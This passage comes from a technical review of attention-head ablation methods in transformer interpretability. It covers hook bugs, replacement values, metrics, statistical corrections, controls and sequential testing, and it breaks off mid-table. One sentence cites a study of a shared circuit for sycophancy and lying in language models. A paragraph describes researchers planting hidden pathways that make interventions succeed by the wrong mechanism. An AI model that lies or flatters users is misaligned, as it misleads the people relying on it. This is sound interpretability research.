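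This single-author study covers two small models from the same family and doesn't show how common the mistake is. Other head studies, such as *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), do intervene on the projection's input. But the arithmetic is the same for any model that joins its heads and mixes them this way, so it makes sense to check every pipeline for the error.

### Testing the hook

Huang's code runs a few automatic tests on a small GPT-2-style model before the experiment starts. They check that:

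- the correct hook zeroes the requested head's entries in the projection's input and leaves all the others unchanged
- removing the hook restores the original output exactly
- the late hook changes the logits while leaving the projection's input untouched.

The last test demonstrates the bug directly. It also shows why checking that an ablation changes the model's predictions isn't enough, since the wrong ablation changes them too.

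We can also check the ablation by subtracting the ablated layer output from the original, which should give exactly what the head writes. In the example, (3, 4, 5, 2) minus (1, 3, 3, 1) is (2, 1, 2, 1), which is head A's row. With the late hook, the difference is (3, 4, 0, 0), which matches neither head.

A hook in the right place can still zero the wrong entries if the code uses the wrong head size. In GPT-2 small, the head size is the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explicitly avoids this shortcut, because a model's designers can set the head size separately. Suppose a model has a residual stream of 2,560 entries and 32 heads of 128 entries each. The long vector then has 4,096 entries, but the shortcut gives a head size of 80. Code that tries to zero head 5 would instead zero entries 400 to 479, which all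 belong to head 3. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating the head size from the actual width of the projection's input.

In many recent models, "one head" can mean either a single query head or a set of keys and values that several query heads share, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) gives an example with 16 query heads and four sets of keys and values. Knocking out one set replaces the outputs of four query heads, or 512 numbers, while zeroing one query head's entries before the projection changes only 128.

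### What to put in the head's place

Zero is only one possible replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into two parts, which makes the alternatives easier to compare. If $z(x)$ is the head's output on prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is its average over some reference set of prompts, then

$$z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation replaces the whole output with the head's output on another prompt, drawn at random from the reference set, and so exchanges $\delta(x)$ for the other prompt's value. Activation patching does the same with a prompt that the researcher has chosen, usually because it differs from the original in one respect. (Many researchers use the last two terms interchangeably.)

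As an example, suppose a head writes a single number, 11 when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Later layers subtract 10 from this number to get the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". These are the results on a prompt where the answer is "Mary":

| Intervention | Head's output | Logit difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | – |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 | Does the model need anything this head writes? |
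| Mean ablation | 10 | 0 | Does it need the head's output to vary with the prompt? |
| Resample ablation | 11 or 9 | 1 or −1 | Does it need the information that differs between prompts in the reference set? |
| Patching from a "John" prompt | 9 | −1 | Does the head carry the difference between these two prompts? |

Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 11, but 10 of that comes from removing a constant that doesn't depend on which name is right. The model relies on this constant, so the effect is real, but it doesn't show that the head contributes 11 to the choice of "Mary".

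### Unfamiliar inputs

An ablation can also create an effect by giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Their response may then not reflect anything they do on ordinary text. This is most obvious with zero ablation, but the mean can be an unusual value too. In the example, the mean is 10, which the head never writes on any prompt.

Resample ablation and activation patching use real outputs, but they combine an output from one prompt with a residual stream from another, and the result can fall outside the model's natural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this with simple geometry. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with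 the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

They then tested three common kinds of intervention on real models, though not head ablation, and all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. They call such a shift harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but "pernicious" if it triggers a computation that the model doesn't perform on natural inputs, because the intervention may then give the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

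In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect the pernicious cases. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed later layers into an unusual state. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify exactly which interventions had succeeded because of them.

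One obvious way to look for interventions that worked for the wrong reason is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so these interventions looked, if anything, more natural than the others. A third measure's AUROC ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 depending on the model and task. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses this third measure to flag suspicious patches, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a patch is sound.

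Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream. They ran the intervention again, but kept every later neuron within its usual range for when the model gives that answer, and measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range (AUROCs of 0.82 and above), but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

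Liu and Chen ran the same test on unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one method on one task, but that method searches for a direction that changes the answer while avoiding the directions the model is known to use. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary patching, but the test would miss the unusual combinations, and Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream rather than on single heads.

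### Does the choice change the conclusion?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their means and found that 87 per cent of the logit difference remained. Miller and colleagues got a lower figure when they used outputs from individual prompts instead of means. When they ablated single connections rather than whole heads, the figure rose, in one version to well over 100 per cent. The figure also changed with the number of prompts used to calculate the means.

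Miller and colleagues also give an example where resample ablation and zero ablation lead to different circuits and neither is wrong. They use a tiny model that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so nothing changes and the connection doesn't seem to belong to the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one and concluded that three search methods failed to recover it fully. But these methods were based on resampling, and when Miller and colleagues compared them with the resampling circuit, all three could recover it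 perfectly.

Later comparisons of zero and mean ablation mostly find that they agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads of Llama-3.1-8B selected for their effect on school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the two methods across six tasks and five models, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the drops in accuracy. However, the circuits included MLPs, and in the two Gemma models one search method selected almost only MLPs, so this is weaker evidence about heads.

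*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a 2025 study of individual units rather than heads, suggests why zero and mean ablation often agree. Their results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in most models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with the highest correlations, the average activation was close to zero, so the two replacements were almost the same. In GPT-2, the average was often far from zero, as in the example with Mary and John.

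If this also holds for heads, the choice matters most in the model on which researchers developed many of these methods. It could affect the results of Huang, who used only zero ablation and notes that mean or resample ablation would be a natural check. The five heads with the largest effects were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Four are in the first two layers, whose output is available to all later layers, and none is among the induction heads that others had found in layers 5 and 6. Mean ablation would help show how much of the five heads' effect comes from removing a constant. *Beyond Importance* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice matters less. It found that zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping values between prompts all identified the same component as most important for factual recall in GPT-2 small, but it compared only 24 large groups of components.

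Activation patching tends to have larger effects than zero or mean ablation. When *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all three on neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, patching caused the largest drop in accuracy, because the inserted value pushes the model towards a wrong answer. A pipeline therefore shouldn't compare one head's patching effect with another's mean-ablation effect.

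The test should also fit the method that selected the heads. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that rank components well for patching do much worse when the test zeroes the components instead. Heads that edge attribution patching selects may therefore fail a zero-ablation test and still carry the difference between the two prompts used in patching.

Some researchers choose the kind of ablation by how clearly it separates their groups of heads. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often separated the groups only weakly, and the main experiments use zero ablation. The paper therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads. That caution is reasonable, but researchers should also fix the kind of ablation before they see any results.

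Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a less arbitrary constant, the one that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{loss when the head always outputs } a\,]$$

If a researcher replaces a head's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, a poor choice of constant can't explain the damage that remains. Finding this constant for every head takes extra work. Running both zero and mean ablation takes less work, and if their results disagree, the size of the head's average output may explain why.

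### Choosing a metric

Huang's audit also shows how a metric can hide the effect of an ablation. Accuracy counts an answer as correct only if each of its tokens is the model's top prediction. GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 0.0 per cent on simple addition, so no ablation could lower it. Its accuracy on the copying task was 99.5 per cent, which an ablation could lower only by changing the top prediction. The probability of the right word could therefore fall a good deal without any change in accuracy.

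Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer:

$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the answer's tokens. Here is how the two metrics would respond to two made-up ablations:

| Task | Probability of the right answer, before | After | Accuracy, before and after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1, 1 | −0.54 |
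| Addition | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0, 0 | −1.39 |

(For copying, this assumes that no other word has a probability above 0.35 after the ablation.)

In Huang's experiment, the average log-probability on the copying task was −0.83, or a probability of about 44 per cent. The model was almost always right, but it typically assigned the right word a probability below one half. Ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which would reduce 44 per cent to about 29. A word with a probability of 29 per cent can easily still be the model's top prediction. On DistilGPT2, accuracy on copying was 90.0 per cent, which left more room to see a change, but accuracy on addition was again zero.

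A fall in log-probability doesn't always show that the model lost an ability. On the addition task, log-probability averaged −7.44, and an ablation could lower it further, but the model couldn't add before the ablation either. A comparison task on which the model gets some answers right and others wrong would be better. Log-probability can also fall because the model has become less certain about everything. The logit difference is less sensitive to this, so both are worth reporting.

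Metrics can also diverge as the intervention gets stronger. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how well simplified versions of a small image classifier matched the original under the same interventions. Three metrics gave statistically indistinguishable results when the interventions were mild, but when they were severe, the match was 0.674 by one metric and 0.578 by another.

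The measured effect of an ablation can even depend on how one averages over prompts. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 in the full model, and 3 and 1.5 after an ablation. The total falls from 5 to 4.5, so 90 per cent remains. But if one calculates the percentage for each prompt first, the results are 75 and 150, which average to 112.5. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher figure for the indirect-object circuit.

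### What a report must state

Asiaee defines an effect as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. Without both, a reader can't tell what the number measures. Miller and colleagues list six settings that define an ablation, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination. The table lists their six settings plus the hook, the inputs and the metric. Its entries describe a hypothetical test of head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small.

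| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Attention heads, each with its own queries |
| What the intervention changes | The head's whole output, as opposed to one connection |
| Place of the hook, and how the researcher tested it | Entries 576 to 639 of the input to layer 9's output projection; automatic tests passed |
| Replacement value | Mean over 500 sentences with three unrelated names, calculated separately for each position |
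| Token positions | Final word only |
| Direction | Ordinary run, with the head's signal removed |
| Set | The head itself, as opposed to everything else |
| Inputs | 200 indirect-object sentences not used to select the head |
| Metric | Mean logit difference before and after, with log-probability alongside |

The token positions chosen for ablation matter because heads in the same circuit act at different positions. The duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit act at the second "John", so ablating them only at the final word would miss their effect. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ablates heads at every position because a later layer can read what a head wrote at an earlier token.

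When heads are redundant, removing a head and restoring it can give different results. In the earlier example, two heads each supply enough signal alone, so removing either from an ordinary run changes nothing. But if we start from the contrast prompt, where neither supplies any signal, restoring either head brings back the whole behaviour. A researcher who tried only removal would discard both heads, but might credit each with the entire task after trying only restoration.

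## Controls and statistics for ablation results

Ablating almost any head changes the model's score a little, because prompts vary and because removing any part of a model disturbs it. To use a drop in score as evidence for a label, a researcher needs to know how large a drop could arise by chance and how much the score would drop if other heads were ablated instead.

### Screening a thousand heads

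The p-value is the usual way to judge whether an effect could be due to chance. It is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if the head had no effect. A test at the 5 per cent level accepts a head when its p-value is below 0.05. If one head is chosen in advance and has no effect, the test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting it.

A pipeline that tests every head takes this risk many times over. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, of which 20 matter for a task, and the test detects 80 per cent of the heads that matter:

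$$0.80 \times 20 = 16 \text{ true} \qquad\qquad 0.05 \times 1004 \approx 50 \text{ false}$$

The pipeline flags about 66 heads, and about 50 of them, or three quarters, do nothing for the task.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each head then needs a p-value below 0.05/1,024, or 0.000049, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole model below 5 per cent. But the stricter cut-off also rejects most of the heads that matter. If all 20 of those heads have equally large effects and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a one-sided test that found 16 of them at the original threshold finds only one or two after the correction.

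False-discovery-rate correction is more lenient. It tolerates some false positives but limits their expected share of the accepted heads to a chosen level $q$. In the most common version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

and accepts every head up to that rank. (The guarantee requires that the tests be independent or positively related.) With $q$ at 5 per cent, suppose the five smallest of the 1,024 p-values are these:

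| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000049 | 0.000049 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.000049 | 0.000098 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.000049 | 0.000146 |
| 4 | 0.00018 | 0.000049 | 0.000195 |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.000049 | 0.000244 |

Bonferroni accepts the first two heads. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first four, provided no later p-value falls below its own cut-off.

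For the model with 20 heads that matter, the rules compare roughly as follows, under the same assumptions as before:

| Rule | Approximate p-value needed | True heads found | False heads accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 16 | 50 |
| False discovery rate of 20 per cent | 0.0015 | 6 | 1.5 |
| False discovery rate of 5 per cent | 0.00012 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni at 5 per cent | 0.000049 | 1.6 | 0.05 |

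With about 3.6 times as many prompts, the Bonferroni test would again find 16 of the 20 heads. A false discovery rate of 20 per cent may be good enough for choosing heads to study further, but a report that names heads as established should use a stricter rule.

A correction for multiple testing covers only the tests that the researcher counts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which proposes a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 18 interventions (three methods on each of six models), and 14 remain significant at 5 per cent. The paper attributes the other four results to causes such as a baseline already at its ceiling, so they are not evidence that the heads have no effect. Such a correction doesn't cover an earlier search for the heads, which needs its own correction or separate data.

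### The smallest p-value that random draws can give

Researchers often get a p-value by comparing the selected heads with random sets of the same size. If $k$ out of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, Huang computes

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The added ones count the selected set as one of the draws, so the p-value can never be zero. With 1,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Bonferroni over 1,024 heads requires a p-value about twenty times smaller, so no head could pass, however much damage its ablation did. The pipeline would need at least 20,479 draws. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5 per cent has a similar problem, because 21 heads would have to reach the minimum p-value for any to pass.

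A single head in a model with 1,024 heads can be compared with only 1,023 others, and further random draws just repeat them. The p-value for a single head therefore has to come from the variation between prompts. Sets of heads don't have this limit, because there are trillions of ways to choose five heads from 1,024. Testing one set as a whole also needs no correction for the number of heads in the model, provided the researcher chose the set using other data.

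### Why the test needs fresh prompts

Choosing the heads with the largest measured effects also favours heads whose measurements were inflated by noise. Suppose none of 1,024 heads has any effect, but measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.05 nats multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.05}$, or about 0.95.) The highest of the 1,024 measurements will typically be about 0.16 nats, but the same head's measured effect will average zero on new prompts.

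The standard protection is to split the prompts before measuring anything, then choose heads on the discovery set and measure their effect on the held-out set. Huang split 200 copying examples evenly and chose the five heads whose individual ablation reduced performance the most on the discovery half. The ranking of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so the choice depended little on which examples were in the discovery half, though Huang tried only one split.

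*ObserverBench* (2026) uses held-out data and limits the number of tests. The researchers ranked 784 heads by how much they attend to a target value compared with distractors. They ablated only the top 32, on a separate set of prompts, and chose eight using the lower end of each head's estimated range of effects. They then tested the eight as a group on 256 further prompts. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.000064 for 784 heads, but only 0.0016 for 32. However, this approach leaves heads ranked 33rd or lower by attention untested, even if they matter.

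### Random heads and layer-matched heads

Held-out data can show that an effect is repeatable, but ablating an arbitrary head might have a repeatable effect too. Random-head controls measure how much damage to expect from ablating heads chosen without regard to the label. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from all 144 heads.

A random set may still be a poor comparison if the selected heads are concentrated in a few layers. Every later component can use the first layer's output, so ablating heads there may do more damage whatever their function. Layer-matched controls therefore take the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. Huang selected three heads in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11, and each control set had the same distribution. Huang excluded the selected heads from these sets and never used a head twice in one set. Otherwise a selected head could serve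 as its own control, or a single strong head could fill several places in a set.

Ablating one of the selected heads raised the loss on the held-out prompts by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. None of the 1,000 sets in either control raised the loss as much, which gives the minimum possible p-value of 0.001. The heads' layers account for very little of the difference, since matching them raised the control average by only 0.022 nats.

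However, these results are less impressive than they look. Huang selected the heads by their ablation effect, and the ranking hardly changed between the two halves of the data, so the top five were bound to beat nearly every other set of five on the held-out half. The top five heads would pass this test in any model whose heads differ reliably in importance. The test confirms that these heads have unusually large individual effects, but it doesn't show why. Huang also averaged the effects of ablating one head at a time, so the result doesn't show what would happen if all five were ablated together.

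A comparison with random heads is more informative when the heads were chosen for some other reason. Fedorchenko and Alumäe chose the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on repeated random text, then blocked their attention to the speech recording in a transcription task. Nothing guaranteed that heads chosen on text would matter for speech. These are the word error rates, with ranges over three training runs:

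| Model | All heads intact | Top ten blocked | Ten random heads from the same layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

This is good evidence that the heads a text-based score picks out also help with transcription. The control figures are averages over only ten random sets, so a p-value calculated with Huang's formula could not be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. For Gemma, the gap is so wide that this limit hardly matters. For Ministral, it would help to know how much the results varied across the ten random sets.

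Controls can match on more than the layer. *ObserverBench* pairs each selected head with one that scores low on induction but comes from the same layer, shares its keys and values, and has similar attention and similarly large outputs. The researchers rightly did not match on the effects of ablation, because a control chosen for having the same effect would hide the difference they wanted to measure. As a group, the eight selected heads did much more damage when ablated than their controls did, and they still did more when the researchers used zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

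### Damage to other tasks

Heads can pass all these comparisons without being specific to the task. Measuring the ablation's effect on off-target tasks tests for this. If the heads perform copying, ablating them should harm copying more than it harms an unrelated task.

Huang used addition as the off-target task and subtracted the damage there from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the damage to addition was about 0.273 nats, two thirds of the damage to copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large, which gives a p-value of 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, after committing to run it once and report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

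Without that commitment, a researcher could have kept repeating the experiment until the p-value fell below 0.05. The larger run doesn't prove that the heads are equally important for both tasks, but it removes most of the reason to think otherwise. DistilGPT2 gave a quite different result:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying, selected heads (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
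| Damage to copying, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Implied damage to addition, selected heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Copying minus addition, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus addition, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

Ablating the selected heads did more damage than either control in both models, but only in DistilGPT2 was the damage clearly greater for copying than for addition. A pipeline that used only the random and layer-matched controls would have given both sets of heads the same description. Even in DistilGPT2, the only evidence that the heads are specific to copying is a comparison with addition, which neither model can do. A pipeline should use several off-target tasks, including some that resemble the target task.

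Each control therefore addresses a different kind of false positive:

| Control | What it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Heads that came top by luck, or whose label holds only on the prompts used to choose them | Heads that harm every task |
| Random heads | Heads with the right attention pattern but no unusual effect | Heads that stand out only because of their layer |
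| Layer-matched heads | An effect that most heads in the same layers share | An effect on many tasks at once |
| Off-target tasks | A real but non-specific effect | A label that names the right task but the wrong mechanism |

None of them reliably exposes a misplaced hook, because the control ablations run through the same faulty code.

### The missing induction head

Huang's copying task requires the model to continue a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads are supposed to do. The five heads whose ablation does the most damage on this task are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. They do not include 5.1, even though it has the highest induction score in GPT-2 small according to Li and colleagues.

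The mismatch shows that the attention score and the ablation effect can pick out different heads, even on a task designed for induction. A pipeline that labelled heads by the score and assumed they would top the ablation ranking would have been wrong here. So would one that took the five most damaging heads and called them induction heads. Neither list refutes the other, however, because there are several ways in which both could be right:

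- Other induction heads may take over when 5.1 is missing. Ablating the induction heads together, with matched sets of the same size as controls, would test this.
- Some of the early heads may supply the signal that 5.1 uses. Head 0.10, for example, is one of the duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit, and induction can depend on such heads. Patching only the connection from the early head to 5.1 would test this.
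- The early heads may support nearly everything the model does, which would fit the damage to addition.
- Zero ablation may exaggerate the importance of the early heads. Mean ablation would test this.
- The inputs differ. Li and colleagues used repeated random tokens, while Huang used very short sequences of common English words.

Head 11.0 needs a separate explanation because it is in the last layer, so its output can't reach a head in layer 5. Huang tested none of these possibilities but published the effects of all 144 heads, so readers can look up where 5.1 ranks.

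### Regulatory heads in a model of cells

A biology study of Geneformer tested labels based on attention against a series of controls. Geneformer is a transformer whose tokens are a cell's genes, ordered by how active they are in that cell. Because attention links pairs of genes, biologists have hoped to use it to infer which genes regulate which others.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, scored all 324 heads of one version of Geneformer by how well their attention recovered known regulator-target pairs from the TRRUST database. The average AUROC was 0.58, and the top five heads reached 0.70 to 0.75. A pipeline that relied on these scores would label the top heads "regulatory heads".

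The causal test used experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time in human cells and recorded which other genes changed. Kendiukhov used the model's attention to predict the affected genes for 280 suppressed genes, then repeated this with various heads set to zero. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704. The p-values here are uncorrected:

| Heads removed | Fall in AUROC | p-value |
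|---|---|---|
| Top 5 regulatory heads | −0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| Bottom 5 | −0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 | below 0.00000001 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 | 0.35 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 | – |

Removing up to 50 regulatory heads made no significant difference, while removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

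Two other kinds of intervention gave similar results. Kendiukhov made the top heads attend equally to every gene, leaving their values unchanged. The AUROC stayed at 0.704 for the top five heads (a statistically significant fall, but of only 0.0004) and 0.703 for the top ten. Doing the same to ten random heads lowered it by 0.0032. Kendiukhov also found that zeroing the MLP in layer 15, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, did not change the AUROC, while zeroing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.0053.

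An ablation might also have no effect because the code doesn't change anything. Kendiukhov checked for this by comparing the model's internal vectors with and without the attention and MLP interventions, and found that all the vectors had changed. Altering the top regulatory heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as altering the same number of random heads.

The comparison with random heads is nevertheless weaker than its tiny p-value suggests. Removing 50 random heads did no measurable harm, so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn. The p-value comes from 280 suppressed genes, so it shows only that removing those particular heads had a consistent effect across genes. Testing whether a typical set of 20 heads would have the same effect would take many random sets, as in Huang's study.

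A bigger problem may be that the ablation test can't detect changes in the later layers. The intact model's score, 0.704, is the same as the one Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the test reads its predictions from layer 13, they can't be affected by layers 14 to 17 or by layer 13's MLP, which comes after the attention. This would explain why several interventions changed the score by exactly zero. It would also explain how ablating the regulatory heads could change the final output so much without changing the score. Attention matched TRRUST best in the later layers, so many of the regulatory heads may come too late to influence the test, whereas a random set would usually include plenty of earlier heads. A layer-matched control would help distinguish a useless head from one that comes too late, and checking whether the intervention changed the attention in layer 13 would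 show which explanation is right.

Evidence besides the ablations also counts against the label. How much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell predicted the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.881, far better than attention did. A model using this and two other simple properties of each gene reached 0.895, and adding the attention scores changed the AUROC by −0.0004. The heads' attention does match known regulation, so the label is correct as a description of that correlation. But it is wrong if it means that the heads help predict what happens when a gene is suppressed, beyond what simple statistics about single genes already provide.

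Kendiukhov applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across 95 p-values from the whole project, and 63 stayed significant. The correction limits false positives among the significant results, but it doesn't support a finding that heads have no effect, because it only makes significance harder to reach. Supporting that finding requires an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter, and a positive control, in which the same test detects heads known to matter. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control.

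### Checking the results too often

All the tests so far assume that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance and calculates the p-value once. An automated pipeline can easily violate this assumption. It might ablate a head on 100 prompts, get a p-value of 0.09, run another 100, and stop as soon as the value drops below 0.05. Each check is another chance for noise alone to push the p-value below 0.05. A head with no effect passes a 5 per cent test about 14 per cent of the time with five equally spaced checks and about 19 per cent of the time with ten, and it will eventually pass if there is no limit on the number of checks.

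Asiaee addresses this with a method called Certified Interventional Fidelity. Instead of a confidence interval that is valid at one sample size, it calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each test. If $\theta$ is the true average being measured and $\delta$ is the permitted error, then

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all the intervals contain the true value at once. The pipeline can therefore check the interval after every prompt and stop at any point.

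The simpler of Asiaee's two constructions divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes. The share for size $n$ is $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. Each interval then extends on either side of the average by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

After 1,000 tests, the interval extends by 0.095. With only one look allowed, the same inequality would give an interval that extends by 0.043, so allowing repeated looks makes the interval more than twice as wide.

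The second construction is usually much narrower. It treats each possible value $m$ of the true average as a bet. Starting with a capital of 1, the program bets on whether the next score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$, choosing the stake $\lambda_t$ from past results only:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$, or 20. The program therefore rules out any $m$ for which the capital reaches 20. Suppose every score is 0.972 and we want to rule out an average of 0.90. At the maximum stake of 0.5, each test multiplies the capital by 1.036, so the capital passes 20 after 85 tests.

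### What the guarantee costs

Asiaee tested the method on sets of heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference restored by inserting the heads' clean activations into a run on a contrast prompt. A set of 13 heads averaged 0.972. To certify that the true average was at least 0.90, the betting method needed 102 tests and the simpler method needed 1,875. The betting method needed slightly more tests than in the example because the stakes start at zero. To certify 0.95, it needed 357 tests, while the simpler method hadn't succeeded after 2,000. Each test compares a clean, a contrast and a patched run, so the number of model runs can be up to three times the number of tests.

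In a separate check on a small image classifier, Asiaee looked at the results after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a value fixed beforehand. Across 500 repetitions per setting, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level requires.

The guarantee requires scores in a fixed range, so Asiaee sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. As a result, a set of heads that overshoots the full model's behaviour looks the same as one that matches it. The prompts must be drawn independently from a stated distribution, and the interventions must also come from a stated distribution. The pipeline may concentrate on interventions that it predicts will fail, provided it chooses each one before measuring the result and reweights the scores to correct for the choice. This helped to find failures but increased the number of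 tests needed to certify high scores, from 64 to 131 in one case with the image classifier.

A certificate also covers only the quantity that the pipeline measured. Certifying that a set of heads recovers 90 per cent of the behaviour doesn't show that a matched set would recover less. To test that, the pipeline should run both sets on the same prompts and calculate a confidence sequence for the difference between them. The method used to calculate the sequence can determine whether the result excludes zero. When Asiaee compared two ways of simplifying the image classifier, the difference was 0.033. The simpler method of calculating the sequence gave a margin of ±0.067, which was too wide to exclude zero, while the betting method gave ±0.016, which was narrow enough.

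Screening many heads still requires a correction. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates, as in the Bonferroni correction. For 1,024 heads, the capital must then reach 20,480 instead of 20. In the example with scores of 0.972, that takes 281 tests per head instead of 85, which is quite feasible for a small model.

The method doesn't protect against false positives when a pipeline revises a set of heads after seeing its test results. If a set fails on the held-out prompts and the pipeline swaps one head and retests on the same prompts, those prompts have become discovery data. The new set needs fresh prompts and its own share of the permitted error, and the failed attempt still counts as one of the tests.

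## Testing the candidate set as a circuit

A pipeline that tests heads one at a time can misjudge them, even with correct ablations and good controls, because it doesn't measure what they do together. Suppose a model's logit difference is the sum of what five heads write. Head 1 writes 4. Head 2 is a backup head, which takes over a function when the usual head is missing. It writes 3 if head 1 is removed and 0 otherwise. Head 3 opposes the answer and writes −1, and heads 4 and 5 write 0. The intact model's logit difference is therefore 3.

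| Heads removed | Logit difference | Change |
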